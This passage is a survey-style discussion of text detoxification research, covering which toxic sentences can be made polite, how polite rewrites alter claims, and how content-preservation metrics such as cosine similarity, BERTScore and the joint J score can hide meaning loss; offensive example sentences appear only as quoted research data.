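Workers refused to rewrite two main kinds of sentence because the content itself was toxic. Some express a hostile opinion without using a rude word, such as "Obviously feminists cant be good mothers or wives", and removing the hostility would mean removing the opinion. Others are strings of obscenities aimed at the reader. They make almost no claim, so removing the obscenities leaves nothing to say politely, as with the slur shouted at two men in the street.

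Logacheva and colleagues preferred to leave out sentences whose content is as offensive as their form, such as "I've finally understood that wiki is nothing but a bunch of American racists". They argue that detoxifying such a sentence would inevitably change its meaning. Leaving these sentences out is sensible for training data, since a model trained on forced rewrites would learn to change people's claims. The team also read through the 671 sentences they had set aside for testing and removed any that could not be detoxified.

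The policy affects what later researchers can conclude. Systems tested on ParaDetox are tested only on sentences that one person has already made polite and others have judged to keep their meaning. Suppose a system keeps the meaning of 90 per cent of these sentences. They make up only 60 per cent of the original 21,000, so the system's true figure for the whole sample could be anywhere from 54 to 94 per cent, depending on how it handles the sentences that have no accepted rewrite. A claim that detoxification "preserves meaning" on this corpus therefore applies to the easier cases.

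### What the workers changed

Workers made only 1.36 changes per sentence on average, though one change could cover several neighbouring words. The average sentence shrank from 12.1 to 10.4 words or word pieces. Deleting or replacing common swear words made up 28 per cent of the edits to Reddit sentences and 22 per cent for Twitter, but only 3 per cent for Jigsaw's Wikipedia comments. People arguing on Wikipedia seem to have offended each other more through what they said than through swearing, which would help explain why workers found those sentences hardest to rewrite.

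Many of the accepted rewrites lose almost nothing. "Dude ham sandwich is the good sh\*t" became "Dude ham sandwich is good", and "what exactly is your f\*cking problem here?" lost only its swear word. But a vulgar word can also describe something. One writer said they had taken something for "a d\*ck joke", which one rewrite changed to "a joke" and another to "a bad joke". Both rewrites leave out what the joke was about, and the second adds an opinion of its quality that the writer never gave.

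Workers also corrected spelling and punctuation and replaced slang with standard English, though nobody had asked them to. Some even replaced neutral words such as "dead", "murder" and "penis" with euphemisms. Logacheva and colleagues concluded that workers treated any sensitive topic as inappropriate and tried to avoid it. This can remove facts from a sentence that was never abusive. For example, changing "He murdered her" to "She passed away" keeps the death but omits the crime and who committed it.

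### Narrower rules and a warning

Later researchers dealt with non-detoxifiable sentences either by narrowing the task or by telling users when a rewrite had changed the meaning. In *Multilingual and Explainable Text Detoxification with Parallel Corpora*, Dementieva, Babakov and colleagues (2024) narrowed the task to vulgar or profane language. Under their guidelines, the message as a whole may be toxic, but it should not involve deep insults or hatred towards people or groups. They added German, Hindi, Amharic, Arabic and Chinese to existing collections in English, Russian, Ukrainian and Spanish, and used 1,000 pairs from each language.

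Annotators found 31 per cent of the German sentences suitable for rewriting (1,103 of 3,521), 33 per cent of the Amharic, 43 per cent of the Hindi, 56 per cent of the Arabic and 72 per cent of the Chinese. These figures don't show that German abuse is harder to make polite than Chinese abuse, because the sentences were selected differently. The German sentences came largely from political arguments and included posts that two experts had labelled as hate speech. The Chinese team selected only comments with at most five toxic words, which had to make up less than half of the text, and still let annotators mark a comment "toxic and cannot be rewritten".

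Even when the task is restricted to vulgar wording, a polite rewrite can remove or add a claim. GPT-4 listed the most frequent toxic terms in each language, and its German list included "Lügenpresse", or "lying press". A rewriter who replaces this with "press" deletes an accusation of lying. In an Amharic example, a speaker calls someone "trash" and refuses to see them, but in the polite version the speaker says "you are not a good person", which turns an insult into a moral judgement that the listener could dispute.

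Khondaker, Abdul-Mageed and Lakshmanan (2024), in *A Framework for Detoxification with Explanations*, kept the sentences that are difficult to make polite without changing their meaning. Their system, DetoxLLM, first explains why a text is toxic and then writes a non-toxic version, even if the meaning has to change. A separate paraphrase-detection model compares the two versions, and if it detects a difference in meaning, the system shows the user a warning along with the rewrite.

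The team tested the detector on two groups of sentence pairs. They used accepted pairs from ParaDetox as examples of preserved meaning, and DetoxLLM's rewrites of sentences that ParaDetox workers had failed to rewrite as examples of changed meaning. The detector classified 83 per cent of the pairs correctly, compared with 79 per cent for the best detector trained on ordinary paraphrases. At that rate, it would miss a warning or give a needless one for about one pair in six. The test may also overstate the detector's accuracy. The team assumed that every DetoxLLM rewrite in the test had changed the meaning. People had written the rewrites in one group and a model those in the other, so the detector could have done well partly by recognising which rewrites came from the model.

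Giving a warning of this kind is still more honest than giving none. A writer who sees it can go back to the original or find another way to make the point. Someone who later reads only the polite version won't see the warning unless it stays with the text.

### Kinds of loss

The ways in which a polite version changes a claim are easiest to see in actual pairs. Those in the table come from ParaDetox workers, from example rewrites that two teams put in prompts to show language models what to do, and from a comparison of rewriting methods. Khondaker and colleagues wrote one of the prompts, and Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Text Detoxification*, wrote the other. The comparison is by Park (2026), in *When Does Span-Guided Detoxification Help?*

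| Loss | Original | Polite version | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target generalised | Women accused of defamation, under a misogynist label, "should be prosecuted" | "All individuals who make false accusations" should face legal consequences | Khondaker and colleagues |
| Predicate weakened | "You're a liar and a fraud." | "You're not being entirely honest" | Park |
| Comparison dropped | The Catholic Church welcomes an unrepentant "serial rapist" more readily than "a married homosexual" | "The church is full of unrighteous people" | Yu and colleagues |
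| Command turned into a request | "delete the page and shut up" | "please delete the page" | Logacheva and colleagues |
| Anger removed | "wtf is this devil sh\*t???" | "So disappointed!" | Logacheva and colleagues |
| Claim reversed | "That was a dumb comment" | "That was a thoughtful comment" | Park |

The polite version turns the demand for prosecution into a principle that almost anybody could accept, including the women the demand was aimed at. It no longer accuses them or anyone else of lying. A reader can't tell from it whom the writer wanted prosecuted, or that the writer was hostile to feminists.

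A polite paraphrase can also change who the sentence is about. Khondaker and colleagues tested DetoxLLM on insults with disguised spellings, such as "id&ot no longer believes in national sovereignty". The system wrote that "I" no longer held this belief, which turned an insult about someone else into a statement about the speaker.

When a predicate is weakened, the polite version usually follows from the original, but the original does not follow from the polite version. Someone who is lying is not being entirely honest, but someone who is not being entirely honest may only have left something out. The full insult that Park used also included the claim that everyone knew the person was fake. The polite version replaced this flat accusation with a report of possible doubts, in which "some might have concerns" about the person's authenticity. Another of Khondaker and colleagues' models weakened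 a complaint that government sucks the life out of an economy to the claim that the government's actions "can negatively impact an economy", which even a supporter of the government would accept.

An insult sometimes gives the reason for a claim. "So why would anyone believe this moron?" suggests that the man isn't credible because he is stupid. ParaDetox workers replaced "moron" with "person". The new question still implies that he isn't credible, but it no longer suggests why.

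In the sentence about the Church, the writer compares how an institution treats two kinds of people and implies that it is unjust to married gay people. The polite version is about the morals of the Church's members. Either claim could be true without the other, since a church of mostly upright people could still turn gay couples away, and a church full of sinners could welcome them. The rewrite also omits "Catholic" and any mention of rape, homosexuality or marriage. It isn't very polite either, since it insults every member of the Church, whereas the original criticised a policy.

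Yu and colleagues gave language models this pair as an example to imitate and asked them to preserve "the original viewpoint and emotional tone". In the same prompt, they told the models to remove all attacks and "politically sensitive material", which makes it impossible to preserve a viewpoint that consists of a political attack. Another example in the prompt turns a question about why people vote for things that hurt them into "Why do people vote bad leaders", which loses the original writer's puzzlement that voters act against their own interests. Yu and colleagues noted that some human-written pairs drift far from the original meaning, and they filtered such pairs out of their training data.

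Making a command or threat polite can remove the order or the threat itself. Of three workers who rewrote "delete the page and shut up", one kept both orders, changing "shut up" to "stay silent". The other two dropped the order to be quiet, and one of them added "please". The threat to burn down a shop would lose even more if it were rewritten as "I would prefer to be paid", because the shopkeeper would not learn of the danger.

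Removing anger often leaves the claim unchanged. A third worker rewrote the complaint about "devil sh\*t" as "Both my computer and phone are broken", which still states the problem. "So disappointed!" is arguably a worse rewrite, because it gives the writer a milder emotion. Swear words can also show degree. "I was f\*ckin bored as sh\*t" became "I was bored", which would be true of someone only slightly bored. A worker who changed "f\*ckin hilarious" to "very hilarious" kept the degree and removed only the swearing.

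Polite rewriting can lead a system to reverse a claim by mistake. If it has to replace "dumb" with something courteous, it can easily pick a word that fits the grammar but contradicts the speaker. DetoxLLM turned an insult and a sarcastic "keep crying me a river" into "Please continue to express your emotions freely, my friend".

A polite paraphrase usually keeps the claim when the offensive word only adds emphasis, as in "your f\*cking problem", or refers to something that a neutral word could name just as well. The claim changes when the offensive word supplies the accusation or the reason for it, or when the speaker's whole purpose is to attack somebody. A rewriter can check by deleting the offensive words and asking whether the sentence's target would still have anything to deny.

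### Keeping the anger and the stance

Several recent projects have tried to remove abuse without making the speaker sound calm or agreeable. *Chinese Toxic Language Mitigation via Sentiment Polarity Consistent Rewrites* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) begins with a customer who complains about a slow delivery, using words like "trash" and "idiot". A filter blocks the complaint, and a very polite rewrite misleads the service agent about how the customer feels. The team therefore built ToxiRewriteCN, a set of 1,556 toxic Chinese texts with rewrites that are still angry, sarcastic or dissatisfied.

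They could do this only for mild abuse. They first removed everything labelled as hate speech or an attack on a group, then filtered the rest down to 5,132 texts that seemed suitable. A language model drafted the rewrites and human annotators reviewed them. The annotators accepted 482 drafts, corrected 1,085, and decided that 709 of the originals weren't toxic at all. They discarded the remaining 2,856, more than half, as too toxic to rewrite. As with ParaDetox, the finished collection contains the texts that people could make acceptable.

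The team then had 17 language models rewrite the texts and used a classifier to judge the tone. The classifier rated between 5 and 22 per cent of each model's rewrites as too polite. Models that kept more of the anger often kept more of the abuse. OpenAI's o1 had the fewest over-polite rewrites, at 5 per cent, but the classifier rated 39 per cent of its output as toxic. It rated 15 per cent of GPT-4o's rewrites as too polite and 18 per cent as toxic. In a separate comparison of 100 pairs, annotators chose the version that better preserved the user's intent while removing toxicity. They preferred the version that kept the tone 79 times and the polite version 21 times. This doesn't show which version a recipient would prefer.

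*AraDetox* (El-Haj, 2026) includes hateful posts. El-Haj took 10,500 posts from Arabic collections of hate speech and abuse and had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite each one in Modern Standard Arabic and three dialects, which gave 84,000 rewrites. He instructed the models to keep the meaning, target, stance, sentiment and intent, while removing insults, slurs, discriminatory expressions and threats. For some posts, these instructions conflict. If a post is intended to threaten, a model can't remove the threat and keep the intent.

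El-Haj's own example shows that the instructions allow a lot of latitude. "No, you are the dog, you pig" becomes "No, rather, you are the one behaving in an unacceptable manner". He considers the criticism preserved, and the speaker does still turn an accusation back on the other person. But calling somebody a dog says nothing definite about their behaviour, so the polite version adds a claim.

Three native speakers checked the rewrites of 300 posts. They judged that 86 to 93 per cent kept the meaning and 12 to 25 per cent introduced new content, depending on the model and the variety of Arabic. They must therefore have judged many rewrites faithful despite the added content. El-Haj thinks the additions mostly supplement the message without altering it. The percentages describe the collection after he had regenerated rewrites that substantially changed the meaning.

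Rewrites in Modern Standard Arabic, the language of news and official writing, lost more of the anger than rewrites in dialect. Three sentiment classifiers rated 72 to 75 per cent of the original posts as negative, compared with 49 to 60 per cent of the Modern Standard Arabic rewrites and 65 to 74 per cent of the dialect rewrites. Formal language may sound calmer whatever its content, so a rewriter who wants to keep somebody's anger should probably keep their dialect too.

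The same classifiers rated only 10 to 11 per cent of the original texts in the Arabic part of the nine-language corpus as negative. The two collections draw on different sources, so El-Haj cautions against a direct comparison. Still, the gap is consistent with the suspicion that corpora limited to sentences that can be detoxified contain the milder ones. He also warns that automatic rewriting can weaken legitimate political speech or remove evidence of abuse, and he recommends human oversight.

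Wang (2026), in *AMEND*, changes how a system chooses between possible rewrites. Many systems add up scores for safety, meaning and fluency, which allows a very safe rewrite to win although it has changed the subject. Wang's formula is

0.55 × (1 − T) + 0.30 × S + 0.15 × F,

where T is toxicity, S is preservation of meaning and F is fluency, each between 0 and 1. Suppose an angry but faithful rewrite has T = 0.4, S = 0.9 and F = 0.9. Its total is about 0.74. A bland remark on another topic, with T = 0, S = 0.3 and F = 1, gets 0.79 and wins. AMEND prevents this by rejecting any candidate with S below 0.72 or F below 0.70 before it compares totals. The bland remark is then out, however safe it is. If every candidate fails, the system accepts none of them, much as a ParaDetox worker could refuse a sentence.

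One language model writes all the candidates, under three different instructions. The first is to change as few words as possible, the second is to turn hostility into firm but civil speech while keeping the speaker's stance, and the third is to paraphrase more broadly. When the system had to choose, it took the minimal edit 57 per cent of the time, the civil version 36 per cent and the broad paraphrase 7 per cent. This suggests that a small edit is often enough, at least for sentences like those in ParaDetox, the only corpus on which Wang tested the system. Wang selected sentences containing words from a list of harmful terms and measured preservation by counting shared words, with no human readers. It is therefore unknown whether the threshold would protect the claim about the Church. The protection also depends on the meaning score, which comes from the same small language model that writes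 the candidates.

### Changing a few words or the whole sentence

Park tested whether people prefer small edits or free rewriting, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to rewrite 60 English sentences in both ways. For the local version, Park gave the model the harmful words in each sentence and told it to rewrite only those. For the free version, Park asked for a respectful rewrite of the whole sentence that preserved its meaning as far as possible. Park wrote half of the original sentences and took the rest from HateXplain, a dataset of social media posts with the harmful words marked by annotators. Park labelled 30 of the sentences "strong" and the other 30 "mild".

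Each of the 31 annotators compared all 60 pairs without knowing which method produced which version. They chose the more appropriate detoxified version or said there was no clear difference, then gave their main reason. A method won a sentence if it received more votes than the other method and more than "no clear difference".

| Sentences | Free rewriting won | Local editing won | Neither won |
|---|---|---|---|
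| Strong (30) | 13 | 14 | 3 |
| Mild (30) | 26 | 1 | 3 |
| All (60) | 39 | 15 | 6 |

Free rewriting won easily overall, but only because of the mild sentences. On the strong ones, the methods were about even. If the mild or strong label made no difference to which method won, a gap this large between the two groups would arise only about once in 8,000 times.

The annotators' reasons show that the two methods fail in different ways. When they chose the free version, their main reason was that the local edit left too much harm (36 per cent of the time) or that the free version removed toxicity more effectively (29 per cent). When they chose the local version, it was mainly because the free one changed too much (42 per cent) or the local one kept the meaning better (27 per cent).

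"You're a fucking waste of space" shows why local editing often lost. The local version removed only the swear word, so the contempt remained. The free version, "You don't seem to be contributing much right now", won by 25 votes to 4. It is much kinder, but it changes the claim from a verdict on the person's worth to a description of how much they appear to be doing at the moment. Annotators had to weigh politeness and meaning together, so a vote for the free version doesn't mean they thought it was more faithful.

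For the sentence accusing someone of lying and fraud, the local version won by 23 votes to 8. It weakened the accusation but still questioned the person's honesty. In the free version, the speaker had "concerns about your actions", suspected a misunderstanding and offered to clear it up. The speaker was now trying to make peace, and the person accused would have had little to deny.

The local method also produced "That was a thoughtful comment" and left "think before you speak" unchanged. This version lost by 26 votes to 4 to "Next time, consider your words more carefully", which keeps the rebuke but only implies that the comment was dumb. Changing fewer words therefore doesn't guarantee a more faithful rewrite, because one wrong word can reverse the claim.

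Park is cautious about generalizing these results. Sixty sentences is a small sample, however many people judge them, and nobody independently checked the labels "strong" and "mild". For the HateXplain posts, "strong" meant hate speech and "mild" meant offensive language. The two prompts differed both in how much the model could change and in whether they listed the harmful words, so the study can't separate those effects. People also judged the output of only one model, which has seven billion parameters and is small by current standards. A stronger model might not replace "dumb" with "thoughtful", and local editing would then lose the meaning of fewer mild sentences.

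## How is content preservation scored, and what can a high score hide?

Park had human readers compare two rewriting methods. Logacheva and colleagues wanted to compare 15 systems on the 671 test sentences of ParaDetox, so they scored the rewrites mainly with programs. The programs rate each rewrite for politeness, similarity to the original and fluency, then multiply the three scores. Developers still use versions of this method. *The Tatoxa System for Text Detoxification in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), for example, applies one to Tatar.

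### Three scores and their product

Style accuracy (STA) is the share of rewrites that a toxicity classifier labels non-toxic. Fluency (FL) is the share that another classifier accepts as well-formed English. Content similarity (SIM) is the embedding similarity between each rewrite and its original, averaged over the test sentences. If u and v are the two lists of numbers,

SIM = cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|).

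To get u · v, one multiplies the matching entries and adds the results, and |u| is the length of the arrow that u describes. For u = (3, 4) and v = (4, 3), the similarity is 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96.

The joint score, J, multiplies the three scores for each rewrite and then takes the average:

J = (1/n) × Σ STA(yᵢ) × SIM(xᵢ, yᵢ) × FL(yᵢ),

where xᵢ is an original, yᵢ is its rewrite and n is the number of pairs. In the simplest version, STA and FL are 1 for a rewrite that passes and 0 for one that fails. Some later versions allow any value in between.

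A high overall score can hide failed rewrites when similarity and style are averaged separately before being combined. *Reformulating Unsupervised Style Transfer as Paraphrase Generation* (Krishna, Wieting and Iyyer, 2020) showed this with a system that was supposed to make informal sentences formal, but copied 40 per cent of them unchanged and replaced the rest with random formal sentences. The copies scored well on similarity, and the random sentences scored well on style. Averaging each score over the test set and then combining the averages gave this system 58.9 out of 100, slightly more than two real systems (58.7 and 58.5). Multiplying the scores sentence by sentence gave it 7.3, while the real systems got 20.0 and 18.6. The paper also surveyed 23 earlier papers and found that only three had combined scores sentence by sentence.

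Copying the input always gives perfect similarity, because the original and the copy have the same vector. In ParaDetox's tests, a baseline that copied every toxic sentence scored 1.0 for similarity and 0.91 for fluency. Only 2 per cent of the copies passed as non-toxic, so its joint score (J) was 0.02.

The product is less good at catching a system that gives up some meaning for some politeness. Suppose one system scores 0.80 for style, 0.90 for similarity and 0.90 for fluency, and a blander one scores 0.95, 0.80 and 0.90. Their products are 0.65 and 0.68, so the blander system wins although it kept less of the original. Something similar happened in ParaDetox's results. CondBERT scored 0.98 for style and 0.77 for similarity, while a model trained on 1,000 ParaDetox sentences scored 0.83 and 0.86, and both had a J of 0.62. Unlike Wang's AMEND, the product has no minimum for similarity, so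 a reader who sees only J can't tell which of the two systems changed more.

### Four ways to compare two texts

BLEU counts the runs of words, usually one to four words long, that a system's output shares with a reference text. It comes from machine translation, where the reference is a human translation. Mir, Felbo and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Evaluating Style Transfer for Text* that using the original sentence as the reference penalises a system for making the changes it was asked to make. Logacheva and colleagues used human rewrites as references instead, but people had changed so few words that the untouched toxic sentences scored 53.9 out of 100, above CondBERT's 42.5. Krishna and colleagues add that BLEU gives important words no extra weight, so dropping "not" may lower the score no more than dropping "the".

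The measure chrF works like BLEU but compares runs of characters, so "fail" and "failed" partly match. Dementieva and colleagues used it to compare rewrites with human ones in nine languages, and used the score as the fluency term in the formula for J. In *SynthDetoxM*, Moskovskiy, Sushko and colleagues (2025) explain that not all of these languages had the data needed to train a grammar classifier. They kept chrF but called it a coarse approximation. A perfectly fluent rewrite scores lower if its wording differs from the human version.

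BERTScore, which Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, introduced, compares individual words or word pieces. A language model gives each one an embedding that depends on the rest of the sentence. Precision, P, takes every word of the rewrite, finds the most similar word in the original and averages these similarities. Recall, R, does the same starting from the words of the original. The final score is

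F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R).

Suppose a rewriter turns "The landlord let the heating fail again" into "The landlord let the heating fail". If identical words score 1 and the best match for "again" scores only 0.4, then precision is 1, recall is 6.4 / 7 = 0.91 and F1 is 0.96. Dropping "again" from a longer complaint would lower the score less, and in one of 20 words F1 would still be 0.98.

*SAGE* (2025) tests whether similarity scores fall in proportion to the amount of text removed. That is a sensible requirement for long documents, but the meaning lost in a polite paraphrase depends little on the number of words dropped. A measure could pass the test and still deduct almost nothing when a paraphrase drops the word "again".

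*Detoxifying Toxic Communication* (Arshadi Soufiani, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used BERTScore to evaluate a tool for rewriting workplace messages. The rewrites had an average F1 of 0.93 when compared with the originals, and the paper concluded that the tool consistently kept the intended meaning. But only 1,469 of the 2,062 rewrites (71 per cent) passed the toxicity classifier. Some of the others may have been close to copies, which would have raised the average, and preserved meaning is weak evidence of skilful rewriting when the text has barely changed. *perturber* (2026), which describes a service for rewording text, avoids this problem by also measuring how many characters have changed.

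The examples that Arshadi Soufiani and colleagues chose to illustrate their tool also show changes of meaning. In one, a colleague calls a piece of work "a mess and a waste of everyone's time", and in the polite version is "not sure the current version fully aligns with the requirements". In another, the sarcastic remark "let's ignore the data again like we did last quarter" becomes a concern that "we may be underusing last quarter's data". The speaker was accusing the team of having ignored data last quarter, but in the rewrite "last quarter" only identifies which data they are neglecting now. In a third, the speaker suggests that a project may be too much for someone who can't meet deadlines, and the rewrite adds an offer of support that the speaker didn't make.

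LaBSE turns a sentence into a list of 768 numbers. *Language-agnostic BERT Sentence Embedding* (2020) introduced it as a model for finding translated sentences across 109 languages. Developers of multilingual detoxification systems often use it because it covers so many languages. To score content preservation, they compare the lists for the toxic sentence and its rewrite, usually by cosine similarity.

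### Why a shared topic earns a high score

An embedding model's similarity scores depend on the pairs it was trained on. For English, Logacheva and colleagues used a model trained on paraphrases to place them closer together than sentences that were not paraphrases. *LEALLA* (2023) describes how LaBSE was trained to separate translations from non-translations in the same way, with an extra margin between them.

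A model can often match paraphrases by recognising their topic. It can pair two sentences about Venezuela's economy, rather than pairing one with a sentence about a wedding, without detecting whether they say the economy is doing well. Paraphrases also tend to share words, which makes them easier to match. Unless the training data include many pairs that differ only in their judgement of the subject, training does little to make the model place praise and criticism of the same thing far apart.

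Reversing a sentence's verdict can barely lower its similarity score. Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, one for the topic and one for the verdict. A favourable sentence about an economy is (3, 0.5) and an unfavourable one is (3, −0.5). Their cosine similarity is (9 − 0.25) / (9 + 0.25) = 0.95, although the sentences contradict each other. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers and don't separate topic from verdict as cleanly, but they can fail in the same way. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares two long sentences about grants, one saying that extra funding "may be available" and the other that it "may very well be available". Their similarity was 0.96, and negating one of them raised it to 0.98. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) attributes such results to the usual definition of semantic similarity, which is based mainly on topic and leaves out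 negation.

Some earlier measures were designed to ignore opinions. Mir and colleagues studied systems that turned negative reviews into positive ones, so a reversed opinion counted as a success. They recommended hiding the evaluative words before comparing the content. Under that method, a review calling "the girls up front" incompetent and one calling them amazing have almost the same content. But when someone detoxifies a complaint, "incompetent" may be the most important part of the content.

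Logacheva and colleagues also found that a higher similarity score isn't always better. Besides paying people to write paraphrases, they searched for usable pairs in ParaNMT, a large collection of paraphrases made by machine translation. They kept only pairs that scored between 0.65 and 0.8. Below that range the sentences often weren't exact paraphrases, and above it they were usually either both toxic or both inoffensive. Even within that range, workers approved only 1,393 of 6,000 pairs.

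Scores from different embedding models can't be compared directly either. El-Haj measured the similarity between Arabic posts and their rewrites with a model called multilingual-e5-large. The averages were between 0.92 and 0.93, and every pair scored above a threshold of 0.70. El-Haj took this as a sign that the core meaning had survived. But according to the page for a sister model, Hugging Face's *multilingual e5 base*, scores normally fall between about 0.7 and 1.0, and only their order matters. A threshold of 0.70 would therefore exclude almost nothing. A reply in a user discussion, Hugging Face's *cosine similarity very high for any pair of sentences*, suggests stretching the scores with the formula

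new score = 2 × (old score − 0.85) / 0.3,

which spreads them between about −1 and 1. El-Haj's averages then become roughly 0.5. That doesn't mean half the meaning was lost, but it looks much less like near-perfect preservation.

El-Haj's comparison with the Arabic part of the nine-language corpus suggests that shared wording also affects the score. The human rewriters of that corpus kept more than half of the words and scored 0.96, while El-Haj's models kept 20 to 29 per cent and scored slightly lower. El-Haj acknowledges that high similarity doesn't guarantee that a rewrite keeps sarcasm, presuppositions, the target or a subtle stance.

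### Deleting swear words beats the human rewrites

ParaDetox shows what these measures reward, because Logacheva and colleagues also had people judge some of the systems. Six language-processing researchers rated the outputs for 200 randomly chosen test sentences, and each output received three ratings. The researchers answered yes or no on whether each output was non-toxic, kept the content and was fluent.

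Delete only removes swear words. CondBERT replaces them with words generated by a language model. ParaGeDi writes a new paraphrase while other models steer it away from toxic wording. BART is a general text-writing model, which the team trained either on the ParaNMT pairs that workers had approved or on ParaDetox itself.

| System | Automatic similarity | Meaning kept, according to people | Automatic J | Good on all three counts, according to people |
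|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human rewrites | 0.77 | Not rated | 0.66 | Not rated |
| Delete | 0.93 | 44.5% | 0.46 | 21% |
| CondBERT | 0.77 | 25% | 0.62 | 15% |
| ParaGeDi | 0.71 | 41.5% | 0.62 | 37% |
| BART, ParaNMT pairs | 0.81 | 70.5% | 0.55 | 50% |
| BART, ParaDetox | 0.86 | 92.5% | 0.68 | 76% |

An average cosine of 0.93 and a "yes" for 44.5 per cent of outputs are on different scales, so they can't be compared directly. The order of the systems is more informative. Delete has the highest similarity in the table, well above the human rewrites, yet people thought it lost the meaning in more than half of its outputs. This test didn't include ratings of the human rewrites, but ParaDetox had accepted them only after other workers agreed that they meant the same as the originals.

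CondBERT has the same similarity score as the human rewrites, but people judged that it kept the meaning in only a quarter of cases. The joint score doesn't correct this. It ranks CondBERT above the BART model trained on ParaNMT, although people rated the BART model's outputs good on all three counts more than three times as often as CondBERT's.

One sentence shows how this can happen. The original is "economies of venezuela, iraq, etc still shit". The systems produced these endings:

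| System | Ending | What happened to the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | "still." | Missing |
| CondBERT | "still exist today." | Replaced by something nobody would dispute |
| ParaGeDi | "still intact." | Reversed |
| BART, ParaDetox | "are still bad." | Kept, though less forceful |

All four versions mention the economies of Venezuela and Iraq and contain the word "still". A model that scores similarity mainly by topic and wording would therefore rate all of them close to the original. But only the last shows what the writer thought. The swear word alone expressed the writer's judgement, so by removing it, Delete also removed the claim.

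Delete made the same mistake when it shortened "your types of examples are idiotic" to "your types of examples are". Such outputs are also ungrammatical, and people rated only 36.5 per cent of Delete's sentences as fluent. It may therefore have received some of its low marks for meaning because raters struggled to tell what a broken sentence meant.

CondBERT must fill the gap left by a removed word, and a replacement that fits the grammar may contradict the writer. It changed idiotic examples to "very interesting" ones and replaced "stupidly inflammatory" with "not necessarily inflammatory". ParaGeDi rewrites the whole sentence, so it can make a wider range of errors. It turned a refusal to obey into "I'll do what you say". It also changed a remark that at least one party cares about people after birth into a claim that at least one party doesn't believe in human life after birth.

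CondBERT and the human rewriters both have an average similarity of 0.77, but probably for different reasons, which the average doesn't show. CondBERT copies most of the sentence but often ruins the part that matters, while people sometimes reword a sentence without changing its point.

### Human versions as a second standard

Newer versions of the recipe also compare the output with a human rewrite. *Evaluating Text Style Transfer* (2025) argues that comparing it only with the original works poorly when a sentence needs a lot of rewording. *GemDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025* (2025) gives the formula from a 2025 competition in detoxifying text:

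SIM = 0.4 × cos(original, output) + 0.6 × cos(human rewrite, output).

Copying the original no longer earns a perfect score. If the human rewrite has a similarity of 0.77 to the original, a copy gets 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.77 = 0.86. An output identical to the human rewrite gets 0.4 × 0.77 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.91, which is now higher than the copy's score. The competition also switched its fluency measure from chrF to xCOMET, a translation metric based on a language model.

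The new formula is only as reliable as the human rewrite it uses for comparison. For example, the ParaDetox rewrite "I was bored" left out how bored the writer was. A system that wrote "I was extremely bored" would keep more of the original meaning but could lose marks for differing from the human rewrite. Using several human rewrites of each sentence would reduce this problem, unless they all left out the same thing.

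Similarity scores also help select training data for later models. Moskovskiy and colleagues had several language models rewrite toxic sentences in German, French, Spanish and Russian. For each sentence, they kept the rewrite with the highest product of style and similarity scores, which produced 16,000 pairs. This removes obvious failures, since a copy gets a low style score and a refusal to rewrite gets a low similarity score. But a rewrite that keeps the topic and changes the claim could still be selected. In one of their Russian examples, "I'm a man and you're sh\*t" was rewritten as "I am a man, and you are wrong". The original insults the listeners but doesn't claim that they are mistaken.

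The team did remove sentences that it considered non-detoxifiable, but it defined the term differently from the ParaDetox workers. It divided the change in the toxicity score by the original score and rejected any example with a result below 0.5. This test doesn't measure whether the meaning is preserved, so "Economies still intact" would probably pass as a successful rewrite of the sentence about Venezuela because nothing in it is toxic.

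### Softened news and added sentences

Entailment can reveal changes that similarity misses. *Multi-Agent Large Language Model Based Emotional Detoxification Through Personalized Intensity Control* (Inoshita, February 2026) describes a system that makes news less upsetting. GPT-4.1-mini rewrote 800 short news articles in two ways. The "balanced" mode replaced sensational words with neutral ones in a single sentence. The "cool" mode did the same and added a sentence of background or definitions to help readers take in the news calmly.

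Inoshita measured the embedding similarity between each article and its rewrite. A separate model then judged whether the article entailed the rewrite, contradicted it, or did neither (neutral).

| Measure | Balanced | Cool |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding similarity | 0.846 | 0.827 |
| Entailment | 95.1% | 27.8% |
| Neutral | 3.0% | 68.6% |
| Contradiction | 1.9% | 3.6% |

Similarity fell by only 0.02 between the two modes, while entailment fell by 67 percentage points. Inoshita attributes the drop in entailment to the extra sentence in the cool mode, which counted as additional information that the article neither guarantees nor contradicts. For example, "Rebels bombed a market" doesn't entail "Rebels attacked a market. The country has been at war for ten years," even if the second sentence is true, because the article doesn't mention the war's length.

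This probably explains most of the drop. Both modes used the same instructions for neutral wording and differed mainly in the extra sentence. A single unsupported sentence prevents entailment, even if the rest of the paraphrase is faithful.

But the neutral label doesn't show that the addition was the only change. A rewrite also counts as neutral if it replaces one of the article's claims with a different one that the article doesn't rule out. The instructions made such losses more likely by requiring the whole rewrite to stay within 20 per cent of the article's length. A 40-word article could become at most 48 words. If the added sentence took up 15, only 33 were left for the news, so the model had to shorten it by at least seven words, either by wording it more concisely or by dropping a detail.

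Inoshita tested only whether the article entailed the rewrite, which doesn't detect omissions. The balanced mode's score of 95.1 per cent therefore shows that it rarely added claims, but not that it kept all the article's claims. A better test would remove the added sentence from the cool version and check entailment between the rest and the article in both directions. If Inoshita is right, the article should entail the rest about as often as it entails the balanced version. The reverse check would show what the rewrite left out. The added sentence would need a separate accuracy check, since neutral background can still be false.

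Inoshita also found almost no correlation between how much a rewrite calmed an article and how similar it stayed to the original (−0.04 for the balanced mode and −0.05 for the cool mode), and concluded that a system can control the two independently. The correlation could also be this low if the similarity score is barely affected by the loss of what softening removes.

Softening articles in the balanced mode cut the combined score for anger, fear and surprise by about a fifth in sports and business, but left it unchanged in world news. Inoshita attributes the lack of change in world news to factual words such as "explosion" and "attack", which the model had been told to preserve.

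## Do the scores agree with human judgement, and what tests meaning better?

A score for content preservation is only useful if it agrees with people who have read both texts. An early check, *A Study on Manual and Automatic Evaluation for Text Style Transfer* (Logacheva, Dementieva and colleagues, 2022), found only a weak correlation between metrics and human ratings across many detoxification models. The metrics also tended to be less reliable for the better models. Competition rankings can depend on the type of evaluation. The system described in *SmurfCat at PAN 2024 TextDetox* (Rykov, Zaytsev and colleagues, 2024) came first in a 2024 competition by automatic scores and second when people judged the outputs.

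### A test set with planted errors

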